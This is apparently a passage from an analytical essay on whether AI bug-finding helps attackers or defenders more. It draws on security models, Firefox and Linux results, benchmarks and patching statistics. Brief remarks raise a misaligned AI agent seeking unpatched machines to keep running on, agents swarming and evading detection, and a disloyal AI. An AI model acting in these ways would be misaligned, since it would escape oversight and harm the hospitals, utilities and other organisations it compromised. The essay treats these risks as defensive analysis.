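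Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that a software's developers and users don't know about. A program has N flaws. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's is enough to find D, and each side's finds are a random selection. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days he gets is

A × (N − D) / N,

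as long as neither side has enough effort to find more than all N flaws.

Suppose an attacker and a defender search equally hard for flaws in a program that has 10. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the two will probably find different flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. The expected number then falls, reaching 0.9 when each finds nine and zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the attacker's early advantage "gap exploitation" and the later reversal "defensive saturation".

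Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of ground invasions, but not in missile defence. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so more missiles get through as both sides fire more. Defenders could reverse this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which the researchers doubted was possible. The later advantage for defenders therefore depends on whether they can cover nearly everything.

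The hacking model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left, and that each side's finds are independent of the other's. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that reasonable changes to these assumptions would leave the basic pattern intact. They applied the model to automated flaw-finding, years before language models were any good at it, and called the short-run effect ambiguous. They expected defence to win decisively in the long run if tools could find the large majority of a system's flaws faster than developers added new ones.

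Different organisations can be at different points on this curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the model to organisations with weak security, where investment is low and further investment by both sides tends to help the attacker. This is one reason the same AI could favour defence at Google but offence at a rural hospital.

### When both sides find the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe counted how many flaws the attacker can expect to hold, but for a break-in he may need only one. If the defender finds and repairs each flaw with probability d, the attacker finds each with probability a, and the two searches are independent, the chance that he holds at least one of N flaws unrepaired is

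1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N.

For a program with 100 flaws and an attacker who finds half of them, this gives:

| Chance that the defender finds each flaw | Unrepaired flaws the attacker can expect to hold | Chance that he holds at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 99% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

A defender who goes from finding 90% of the flaws to finding 99% removes nine-tenths of the flaws the attacker could have used, but the attacker still has a 39% chance of getting in. If both sides have equally good tools, so that the attacker also finds 99% of the flaws, that chance rises to 63%.

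These numbers are bad for the defenders' argument, but they assume that the two searches are independent, which is a poor assumption when both sides run the same model on the same code. Suppose instead that the model always finds the same flaws, whoever runs it. A defender who searches first then removes every flaw the attacker would find, so Buterin's argument about bug-finders works even if the model is mediocre. If the model finds 50 of the 100 flaws, the defender fixes those 50 and the attacker finds none. With independent searches of the same quality, the attacker would expect to find 25 flaws that the defender had missed.

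So the optimistic case does not require defenders to find every flaw. In the example, 50 flaws are still in the program, but the attacker can't find them either. The case depends on the overlap, q, which is the share of the attacker's finds that the defender has already found. The attacker can expect to hold N × a × (1 − q) unrepaired flaws, where q equals d if the two searches are independent and 1 if they are identical.

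The overlap between the flaws each side finds has to be very high. If the attacker finds 50 flaws and the defender has already found 90% of them, five are left. Even a 98% overlap leaves one. Two runs of the same model will not find exactly the same flaws, because its output is partly random and the two sides may use different harnesses, instructions and budgets. The defender can partly compensate by running the search many times. The attacker can also repeat the search, but gains nothing from finding a flaw that the defender has already repaired.

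A stronger attacking model causes a different problem. If it finds the defender's 50 flaws and ten more, the attacker still has ten ways in after she repairs her 50. Running her model again won't help if those ten are beyond its ability. If she has the stronger model and repairs all 60 flaws, an attacker who can find only 50 of them has no way in. On these assumptions, the result depends on who has the better model when the search takes place. The calculation also treats a flaw as gone once the defender has found it, although users may take months to install a patch.

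Before AI tools, attackers and defenders seem to have found very few of the same bugs. In the mid-2010s the security company HackerOne worked with researchers from MIT and Harvard on a model of the market for zero-days. According to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, the model's data showed a 9% overlap between the bugs that attackers and defenders found in young software, and 0.8% in mature products. At 0.8%, the bugs defenders found would include almost none of those in the attackers' stockpile. Garfinkel and Dafoe recount that the computer scientist Eric Rescorla made much the same argument in 2005.

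HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* recommended paying for tools and techniques that help people discover vulnerabilities, concluding that this would drain attackers' stockpiles more efficiently than paying for individual bugs. Garfinkel and Dafoe gave one reason why this might work. Attackers and defenders who use highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than those who work in their own ways, and greater overlap favours the defender.

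### Shared blind spots

The 50 flaws that neither side can find stay in the code, and they are harmless only until someone finds them with a better model or a human expert notices what the models missed.

Defenders can reduce the number of missed flaws by searching with several models. Suppose two models each miss 10 of the 100 flaws. If their misses are independent, only about one flaw will be missed by both. But Demski's point about similar training applies here too. If eight of the ten misses are the same, the second model finds only two of the flaws the first missed, rather than about nine.

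Because the models are similar, a defender's search will catch most of the flaws that an attacker with a comparable model would find. But for the same reason, searching with a second model adds little protection against an attacker whose model is better than both.

It is also harder to know how many flaws are left when two models tend to find the same kinds. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. We can estimate the number of flaws in a program the same way. If two independent searches find 50 flaws each and 25 are in both, the program probably has about 100 (50 × 50 / 25). If 45 are in both, the estimate drops to about 56. But a high overlap might only mean that both models are good at finding the same kind of flaw, in which case the program could have hundreds more, even though the estimate would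 suggest that the searches had found nearly all of them.

### Firefox, Linux and a hobby project

Mozilla has published more about its results than most software makers. Early in 2026, Anthropic ran its Claude Opus 4.6 model on nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files and says it sent Mozilla 112 reports. Firefox 148 fixed 22 security bugs from that work. Mozilla then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate and 11 were low.

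In 2025 Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month. In April 2026 it fixed 423. That total includes the 271, another 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 that Mozilla found itself, about two-thirds of them with the same AI system. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old and had gone unnoticed despite years of fuzzing and expert attention.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes from this that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." It argues that attackers have long profited from the gap between the bugs that machines can find and those that only people can find. A patient attacker could spend months looking for a single bug that machines would miss, while defenders lacked the resources to look for all of them. If machines can find every bug that people can, everyone can find bugs with little effort, and attackers gain much less from patience.

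Mozilla reported that it had seen no category of flaw that people could find but Mythos couldn't, and that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw Mythos did. It therefore doubts that future models will find entirely new forms of flaw that people can't understand. Programmers build Firefox in modules so that they can reason about it, which limits how strange its bugs can be. Mozilla believes that the defects are finite and that "we can finally find them all".

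The first observation is impressive. The second is weaker support for the conclusion, because it describes what one model found, and a stronger model might find something else. Even if every flaw in Firefox is of a familiar kind, there could still be many of them. Any program has a finite number of flaws at a given moment, but programmers can add more as they write new code. A project that adds 100 flaws a year and catches 99% of them before release still ships one a year. Mozilla rightly plans to scan new code as programmers submit it. It also acknowledges a risk that AI-assisted development will make programs too complicated for people to understand, so that bugs grow more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

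By November there was some evidence of how many flaws the April search had missed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Some of these may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April. If all 81 were there already, the Mythos search behind Firefox 150 found about 69% of the high-severity flaws that the two searches found between them (180 of 261). That is a very good result for a browser that experts had been examining for two decades, but it is far below 99.9%. Mozilla itself wrote in May that it still had hidden bugs to find.

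Chrome, like Firefox, has had many flaws. Google fixed a record 429 of them in June, according to a Chinese-language report on Mozilla's growing repair work (Ho, 2026).

In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake, the maintainer of the free program-analysis tool radare2, says that he got early access to OpenAI's security tools and fixed all the bugs they found early in the year. In October he applied to use a free scanning service that Anthropic had just announced, and two weeks later he received 372 more reports. He tested them and found no false positives. Radare2 has over a million lines of code, and he maintains most of it himself as a hobby.

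An attacker with Anthropic's scanner could therefore have found hundreds of flaws in a program whose owner had already cleaned it up with another leading company's AI. This is evidence against a large overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find, though it is hard to say how strong. Months passed between the two searches, so Anthropic may have had a stronger model by then, and some of the bugs may have been new. Pancake also gave much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which builds the program, runs it and verifies each finding. If the harness explains most of the difference, two people with the same model could still get very different results, and having the same AI as attackers would protect defenders less than one might expect.

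Linux gives a rough measure of how much one AI search overlaps with everyone else's work. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reported that a third of the flaws OpenAI's model found were already under public discussion. That is much higher than 0.8%, but it leaves more than 600 that apparently were not. Attackers don't usually announce what they find, so nobody knows how many of those 600 someone had already found and kept secret.

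### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox has, so we can't work out what share Mythos found from Mozilla's figure of 271. Testers can measure that share if they plant the flaws themselves. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams entered automated systems that had to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted the flaws, so they could count how many the systems missed.

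The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly 80%, and patched 43 of them. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37%. The seven systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

Finding four in five planted flaws was a remarkable result for 2025, but that rate would still leave attackers with flaws to exploit. If there are 100 flaws, and a defender finds 80% of them while an attacker independently finds half, the attacker will have an expected ten that the defender missed. The 80% figure also combines the results of seven systems, and most defenders would run only one. Today's models are much stronger, though. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than the ones programmers introduce by accident.

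BountyBench, which Andy Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2025, scores attack and defence on the same software. It uses 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. In the Detect task, an agent must find a flaw and demonstrate it. In Exploit, it gets a description of the flaw and must produce a working attack. In Patch, it must repair the flaw so that the known attack stops working. Each agent had up to three attempts, and the best scores were 12.5% on Detect, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch.

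For the agents of 2025, finding a flaw was much harder than exploiting or patching it. The high Patch score is only partly encouraging for defenders, because a patch that stops one known attack may not stop a variation of it, and an agent can't patch a flaw that nobody has found. Detection has since improved so much that the 12.5% score is mainly useful for showing how quickly it changed. The evaluation's design is still valuable because it also measures defence, which most cyber evaluations don't.

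The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, mostly runs evaluations of that kind. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reported the institute's finding that Mythos could carry out multi-stage network attacks on its own. One of the institute's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model completed all 32 steps in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts each, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the newer model's favour about 3% of the time.

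The Last Ones tests whether a model can carry out many steps in sequence more than whether it can discover new flaws in well-maintained software. It is relevant to the flaw-finding argument because it shows how much performance can change between neighbouring versions of a model. ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, shows the same thing. The Hacker News reported that GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. A defender one version behind may face an attacker whose model scores about 50% higher. Neither test lets a defender with the same model search the system first, so neither measures how much of the attacker's advantage would remain if the defender did.

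### Forty-four effects and no single answer

Finding flaws is only one of the ways AI changes computer security. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, tried to cover all of them in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He collected nine arguments from earlier work that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. He added 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict from a paper by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. He then considered how AI would change each one and ended up with 44 expected effects.

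Some of the arguments in his collection are familiar, such as the attacker's need for only one success. Others have little to do with who finds more bugs. Attackers choose when to strike, for example, and defenders have more bureaucracy. Defenders also have to keep their systems running, so a hospital can't install a fix that might crash its patient records. An attacker may not care what he crashes. But defenders can watch their own networks, and an attack takes time, which gives them a chance to notice it.

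Lohn found that AI would strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged. He declined to say whether it will favour offence or defence overall. He considered several levels of AI ability, from the status quo to systems that break what now look like hard limits, and several levels of access, from tightly controlled models to models anyone can get.

Lohn also had trouble defining "balance". It can refer to what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how far a weak country can pressure a strong one, or even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. These measures can move in different directions. Even cost, the simplest of them, is hard to estimate, and the figures he had compiled earlier for offensive operations differed by a factor of a million. Like Slayton, he thought the answer depends on who is fighting. The attackers he considered range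 from governments to thrill-seekers, and the defenders from national agencies to small firms that cannot afford a security team.

Lohn has good reasons for not giving one overall answer. An average across governments and small firms would not help either decide what to do. He examined which way AI might push the balance, not whether cyberspace favours attackers today, and he called his individual judgements preliminary. He thinks it is more useful to look for technology and policy that push the balance towards defence, wherever it currently stands.

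His list of defensive advantages includes the fact that defenders determine the digital terrain, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Researchers had several times escaped the browser's sandbox by altering certain shared objects in its code. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects by default, rather than fixing each escape route separately. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw that the models had tried this approach many times and failed. A change like this protects against flaws that the defender has never found, so it depends much less on both sides having the same AI.

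## Repairing flaws before they are exploited

Defenders who find a flaw first have a head start, but they can lose it during the repair. In November 2021 a security researcher privately told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used in a huge number of programs. Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw 15 days later. Lohn and Jackson (2022) wrote in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* that the internet still had many vulnerable systems four months after the announcement, and they expected trouble for years. Better AI might have shortened the 15 days before the announcement, but it is less clear what it could have done about the systems that remained vulnerable long afterwards.

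### From report to installation

A repair usually goes through six steps:

1. Report. Whoever found the flaw tells the software's developer, usually in private. AI can write a report in seconds, which is partly why developers now get so many.
2. Confirmation. The developer checks that the flaw is real, discards duplicates and judges how serious it is. AI can make a first pass at this, as Anthropic recommends in guidance that Jeff (2026) quoted on a mailing list.
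3. Patch. AI can draft one in minutes, but someone who knows the program usually has to decide whether it is the right repair.
4. Testing. The developer makes sure that the patch closes the hole and breaks nothing else. AI can write and run many of the tests.
5. Release. The developer publishes the patch. A browser maker can do this quickly, but the maker of a medical device may have a long safety process to go through, and the maker of an old router may no longer exist.
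6. Installation. The owner of each machine installs the patch. Phones and browsers mostly do this automatically. A hospital or factory may have to test the patch again on its own systems and then wait for scheduled downtime, and some devices cannot accept updates at all.

AI helps most with confirming flaws, writing patches and testing them. A developer does that work once per flaw, but the patch then has to be installed on every affected machine.

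Human work can slow repairs well before a fix is installed. The US standards agency NIST, which runs a national database of known vulnerabilities, reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, NIST began in April 2026 to prioritise flaws that attackers were already using and flaws in government and critical software. It stopped scheduling prompt analysis of the rest.

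Open-source maintainers have fewer people to share the work. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *We Get the Infrastructure We Pay For* (2026) that hobbyists maintain a surprising amount of the world's computerised infrastructure without pay. Pancake had to test hundreds of reports, but he was luckier than some maintainers because all the reports were real.

Anthropic reported that Claude had made more than 23,000 findings under Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found that only 126 of these findings had led to published vulnerability records by mid-2026, and that more than 150 had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline without an update. Garrity took this as a sign that people had overhyped AI's ability to find flaws. But the numbers would be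 much the same if many real flaws were waiting for overworked maintainers to deal with them.

### How a patch gives the flaw away

Anyone who compares a program's code before and after a patch can see where the developer made the change, and often why. Releasing a patch therefore starts a race between the owners who need to install it and attackers who can now work out what it repairs. In a note quoted by bruceb (2026), Microsoft warned customers that patches "can be studied and reasoned about faster" and should be applied quickly.

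Linux developers used to fix serious flaws in public without drawing attention to them, tell only a closed group why the changes mattered, and rely on nobody else noticing. In May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim followed this custom after realising that the repairs for a flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, jefftk (2026) recounts that someone outside the group spotted Kim's fix, understood it and published the implications. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, described a similar case in which a blog post explained a fix within three hours, according to The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*.

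With AI, this kind of monitoring takes little effort. When jefftk gave three leading models the Linux fix with its description, all three identified it as a security patch. Given only the changed code, one classified it as definitely a security patch, one as probably and one as probably not. He ran each test once and had no control group, so the results show that the models can identify such a patch but are weak evidence of how reliably they do so.

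Keeping the flaw secret for longer is also risky. Another researcher independently reported a related flaw only nine hours after Kim did. This overlap between searches helps a defender who searches first, but it also makes waiting dangerous, because an attacker may be about to find the same flaw. Many developers still get 90 days to prepare a repair before the finder publishes. Jefftk would prefer very short periods of secrecy that keep getting shorter, which AI makes more practical by speeding up the repair. Torvalds has gone further and changed how Linux handles flaws that AI finds, because he considers them "pretty much by definition not secret".

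### The exposure window

Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. The share still exposed t days after the patch comes out is

0.5^(t/30).

If an exploit appears after 30 days, half of the machines are exposed to it. If it appears after one day, about 98% are. The same formula with faster patching gives:

| Time owners take to patch half the remaining machines | Exposed if the exploit appears after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
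| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 98% | 85% | 50% |
| 7 days | 91% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 day | 50% | 0.8% | almost none |

To get the share of unpatched machines down to 10% by the end of the first day, owners would have to patch half of the remaining ones about every seven hours. Automatic updates might achieve that for a browser, but no hospital could do it for all of its equipment.

Defenders do better if we count how long machines stay exposed. At the 30-day rate, the average machine is exposed for about 22 days if the exploit appears on day 30, and about 42 days if it appears on day 1. So an attacker who works thirty times as fast only roughly doubles the exposure. If owners then patch ten times as fast, the average falls from 42 days to about three and a half. Once attackers can write exploits almost immediately, more speed helps them little, but defenders can keep reducing exposure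 by installing patches faster.

Which measure matters depends on the attack. A criminal gang that breaks into a few companies a week will do less harm if defenders patch flaws sooner. If a swarm of agents could break into every exposed machine within hours, the harm would depend mostly on the share of machines exposed at the start. Patching a machine later does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

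### Lohn and Jackson's model

Lohn found no overall answer in his later study of 44 effects, but he and Krystal Jackson had reached a more definite conclusion in 2022 about the race between patching and exploitation. For each day after a flaw becomes public, they multiplied the share of machines still unpatched by the chance that attackers have an exploit. They estimated both from older data, in which owners took about 100 days to install half of the available patches and about half of flaws had an exploit within 50 days.

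On day 55 about 78% of machines are still unpatched and about 52% of flaws have an exploit, so attackers can exploit 41% of systems. That is the peak. After a year the figure is 8.5%. Lohn and Jackson published the equations in a companion paper, and working through them for day 100 gives:

| What changes | Systems that attackers can exploit on day 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 37% |
| Developers write patches instantly | 31% |
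| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% |
| Both sides write instantly | 50% |
| Owners install patches five times as fast | 10% |
| Both sides write instantly and owners install five times as fast | 3% |

If AI made both sides infinitely fast at writing code, defenders would be worse off than before, with 50% of systems exploitable rather than 37%. Developers were already quick at writing patches, so they had less time to save than attackers did. Parity in writing code is therefore not enough for the defenders' argument. Faster installation helps far more than faster patch-writing, although even in the table's last case about 97% of machines would be exposed on the first day. (Lohn and Jackson's summary puts the benefit of fivefold faster installation on day 100 at a 400% decrease, which is impossible. Their equations imply a fall of about three-quarters.)

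The model covers only flaws that become public before a patch exists, roughly one in five. Defenders get a head start on the others. The model also assumes that attackers can use an exploit everywhere as soon as they write it, that the delays are independent of one another, and that every owner eventually installs the patch. Lohn and Jackson did not trust the exact numbers and hoped mainly to get people to state their assumptions.

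They also modelled the rate at which a search discovers flaws after t weeks as C × t^−α, where C is roughly the initial rate and α is how quickly the rate falls. They used an α of 3 for simple fuzzing and 0.4 for a crowd of human bug hunters. If α is above 1, the search finds a limited number of flaws however long it runs, while below 1 the total keeps growing. With their estimates, a fuzzer would find about 43 flaws in a program and then almost no more. The human crowd would find around 100 in the first year and more than 400 within ten years.

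Lohn and Jackson concluded that tools which only search faster should help defenders, but that more creative ones could do harm by turning up new flaws for years after software is released. Models like Mythos are both faster and more creative. This could be excellent for new software, since a developer might do ten years' worth of bug-hunting before release. The warning applies better to software already running on millions of machines, where each discovery starts another race to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

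### How fast each side moves now

Attackers have become much faster since the period covered by Lohn and Jackson's data. Google's security company Mandiant tracks the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025. A negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was available, so installing patches instantly would not have stopped all of them.

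The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026 and found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *Exploitation in 2026* (2026), by CrowdSec, which collects data from 500,000 servers, reports that attackers used 36% of 332 exploited flaws within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. Attackers move even faster when code that demonstrates a flaw is published. CrowdStrike found that they exploited 91% of such flaws within 48 hours, the fastest within 35 minutes (Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*).

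Garrity's figure is very different. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. His data include many older flaws that attackers only recently began to use. All of these measurements leave out flaws that nobody exploits, which are the great majority. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in those six months, equal to 1.4% of the number published. About 200 were exploited within a month of publication, almost the same number as in comparable earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had risen 45% in half a year. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI.

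So the surge in discoveries had not yet caused a similar surge in attacks. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek made the same point in October when he said that only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked involved operational use of AI. That may change. The credit-rating firm Moody's thinks high computing costs and restricted access to the best models are holding attackers back for now.

Defenders have not sped up nearly as much. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. The data end in October 2025, so AI-assisted flaw-finding does not explain the decline, as Help Net Security pointed out in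 *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days for flaws known to be exploited and 107 days for others, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). If attacks begin on day three, the exposure formula gives 95% of machines still exposed with a median of 43 days, and 98% with a median of 87.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs, which show why the median can mislead. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) reports that 35% of instances of known exploited flaws were still open 28 days after the government listed them, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9% looked likely to stay open indefinitely. If the share still open halved every 30 days, 52% would remain on day 28 and 0.02% after a year, so owners do better than the formula at first and much worse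 later. They were closing more flaws than ever, but the number of instances had grown almost eightfold in four years, to 527 million. Abbasi concluded that only automatic repair can close the gap. Qualys sells security software and could benefit from that conclusion, but its data support him on the volume of work.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged executives to act in "months, not years", as quoted in Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. That month CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and let less important ones wait. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. The order gives them 180 days, until early December, to prepare (Smith, 2026, in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching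 by Risk*). It does not bind hospitals, schools or local water utilities.

### Hospitals, schools and water utilities

A hospital cannot switch off a scanner in the middle of an examination, and often only the manufacturer may change the scanner's software. A school may have one or two technicians, who leave big updates for the holidays. A water utility may depend on decades-old controllers whose supplier no longer writes patches. Using AI to write code faster can do little to shorten these delays. When Tenable examined one exploited flaw in Cisco network equipment, the education sector and the energy and utilities sector were among the slowest to fix it. This is consistent with the constraints described here, although it covers only one flaw.

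Being unattractive targets used to give such organisations some protection. Moody's expects AI to make attacks on smaller organisations cheaper and therefore more worthwhile. A misaligned agent might also target them simply to have somewhere to keep running. For a lasting loss of control, the 9% of flaws that nobody repairs may matter more than the median.

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan suggest treating equipment that owners cannot patch differently from equipment they can patch, by wrapping it in more restrictive layers. For example, a utility could put a newer device in front of an old pump controller and let through only the few commands that the pump needs. This leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to reach, and the utility can update the outer device if it has the money and staff. CSIS's *Making AI Work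 for Cyber Defenders* proposes that the US government help municipal water systems and electric utilities with funds, expertise and open-source tools.

### Who pays for mistakes

Automatic repair would give attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but AI makes mistakes, and these usually hurt a defender more than an attacker. Jeff quoted Anthropic's advice and then asked, of AI that finds and fixes bugs on its own, "What could go wrong?" Lohn and Jackson note that an unreliable patch can be as harmful as an attack. The faulty security update that grounded flights in 2024 did its damage because so many machines installed it quickly.

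An attacker can discard failed attempts. If an attempt works one time in 20, he has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries. A defensive system that takes 10,000 automatic actions a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes ten mistakes, and one of them might disconnect an intensive care unit. The essay *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, by bulutmf, gives a real example of an attacker tolerating errors. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 targets. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and the campaign continued even though Claude occasionally invented credentials or presented public information as secret.

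However, retrying sometimes risks detection. An attacker searching his own copy of a program can fail a million times without anyone noticing, but on someone else's network each failure may set off an alarm. In Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing, an attacker using ordinary emails does best by sending an organisation 26, which gives him a 28% chance of getting in undetected. If AI writes the emails as persuasively as a skilled human would, he does best by sending nine, and his chance rises to 84%. If automatic filters then catch a quarter of the messages, he does best by sending two, and his chance drops back to 28%. So good detection can remove much of the benefit of retrying, at least if the attacker minds being caught, which an agent willing to sacrifice itself for a swarm might not.

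Bulutmf would let AI propose repairs freely but restrict what it can do without further checks. Defenders can try a patch on a copy of their systems, install it on a few machines first, and reverse it if something breaks. Attackers rarely have such a good copy of the target. Schneier suggested in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that AI could build these test environments too. A tool can also check each patch by running the input that triggered the original flaw along with the program's existing tests. Careful checking takes time, though. If a hospital patches ten machines and watches them for two days before patching the other thousand, those thousand stay exposed in the meantime. It might reasonably skip the wait when attackers are already using the flaw.

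### Removing whole classes of flaw

Developers can avoid many of these races by making flaws less likely. Older languages such as C and C++ let a program read or write the wrong part of memory, which attackers can often exploit. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's list of the five most common weaknesses among the government's known exploited flaws includes reading past the end of a block of memory, writing past it, and using memory after the program has released it. Safer languages deal well with these three, but they help much less with another weakness on the list, which lets an outsider choose which file a program opens.

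Rewriting old code used to be too expensive for most organisations, but according to Anthropic's guidance, AI can now help them migrate from legacy systems faster. A rewrite can introduce new mistakes, and it has to reach the same machines that were slow to install patches. But one successful installation can make dozens of later patches unnecessary.

Formal proof goes further than testing, which can check only some cases. Engineers write down exactly what a program must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the code meets those requirements in every case. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core that controls what other programs may do). Researchers in Australia completed its proof in 2009. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years.

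AI could greatly reduce the work of writing such proofs. A simple program can check them, so defenders don't have to trust the AI that wrote them, which matters if that AI might be disloyal. But someone still has to state the right requirements, as Buterin's point about human intentions implies, and a proof doesn't protect against hardware faults or stolen passwords. It looks feasible to prove that the code separating a hospital's medical devices from the internet is correct, but not, at least for now, to do the same for everything the hospital runs.

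### Schneier's short and long term

Schneier expects AI to help attackers first. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, he wrote that attackers had long held the advantage and that AI threatened to make that advantage complete. He added that people could no longer assume they would have time to patch a flaw after it became known, or that withholding the details would protect them.

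The essay then describes four overlapping developments that could help defenders, all of which Schneier and his co-authors called speculation. First, AI makes expert flaw-finding available to many more people. Second, companies make it a routine operation. Third, developers build it into the way they write software, so that they repair flaws before release. Fourth, organisations run "self-healing" networks, in which AI finds and patches flaws in purchased software without waiting for the supplier. This last development would shorten the installation delay. However, it is unclear who would be liable if a customer's AI broke a supplier's product, and Schneier has since written that software licences would have to change.

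His 2026 essays are more explicit about timing. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he predicted that the short term would be more dangerous, because many systems will go unpatched and because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them. In the long term, he expected automatic repair to make software much more secure. He and Raghavan thought that defence would "eventually, probably" gain the advantage, after perhaps a few years of constant hacks.

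This order of events is plausible and fits Lohn and Jackson's model, in which faster code-writing helps attackers until installation catches up. The long-term forecast is less certain than the short-term one because it depends on suppliers, customers and regulators changing their habits. A few bad years followed by a much safer internet may be acceptable to someone worried about ransomware, but that prospect is less comforting to someone worried about a lasting loss of control, because Amodei's window of March to September 2027 falls within those years.

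## Who gets the strongest models first

To say that defenders have the same AI as attackers is to make a claim about access. A frontier model reaches people in stages, and different attackers and defenders gain at each one:

| Who can use the model | Attackers who gain | Defenders who gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own staff and systems | The model itself, if it is misaligned, or a dishonest employee | The developer |
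| Selected partners | A dishonest partner, or someone who hacks one | Large software makers, and their customers once they install the patches |
| Paying customers | Criminals and spies who get past refusals and account checks | Organisations with the money and staff to use it |
| Anyone, once an open-weight model catches up | Anyone with the hardware, and no company can cut them off | Anyone with the hardware, including volunteers whom the companies turned away |

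A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to wait for access. This is one reason Amodei, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wanted developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards for their weights.

The stages have no fixed length. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. Anthropic was still restricting Claude Mythos Preview to partners eight weeks after announcing it.

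### Project Glasswing

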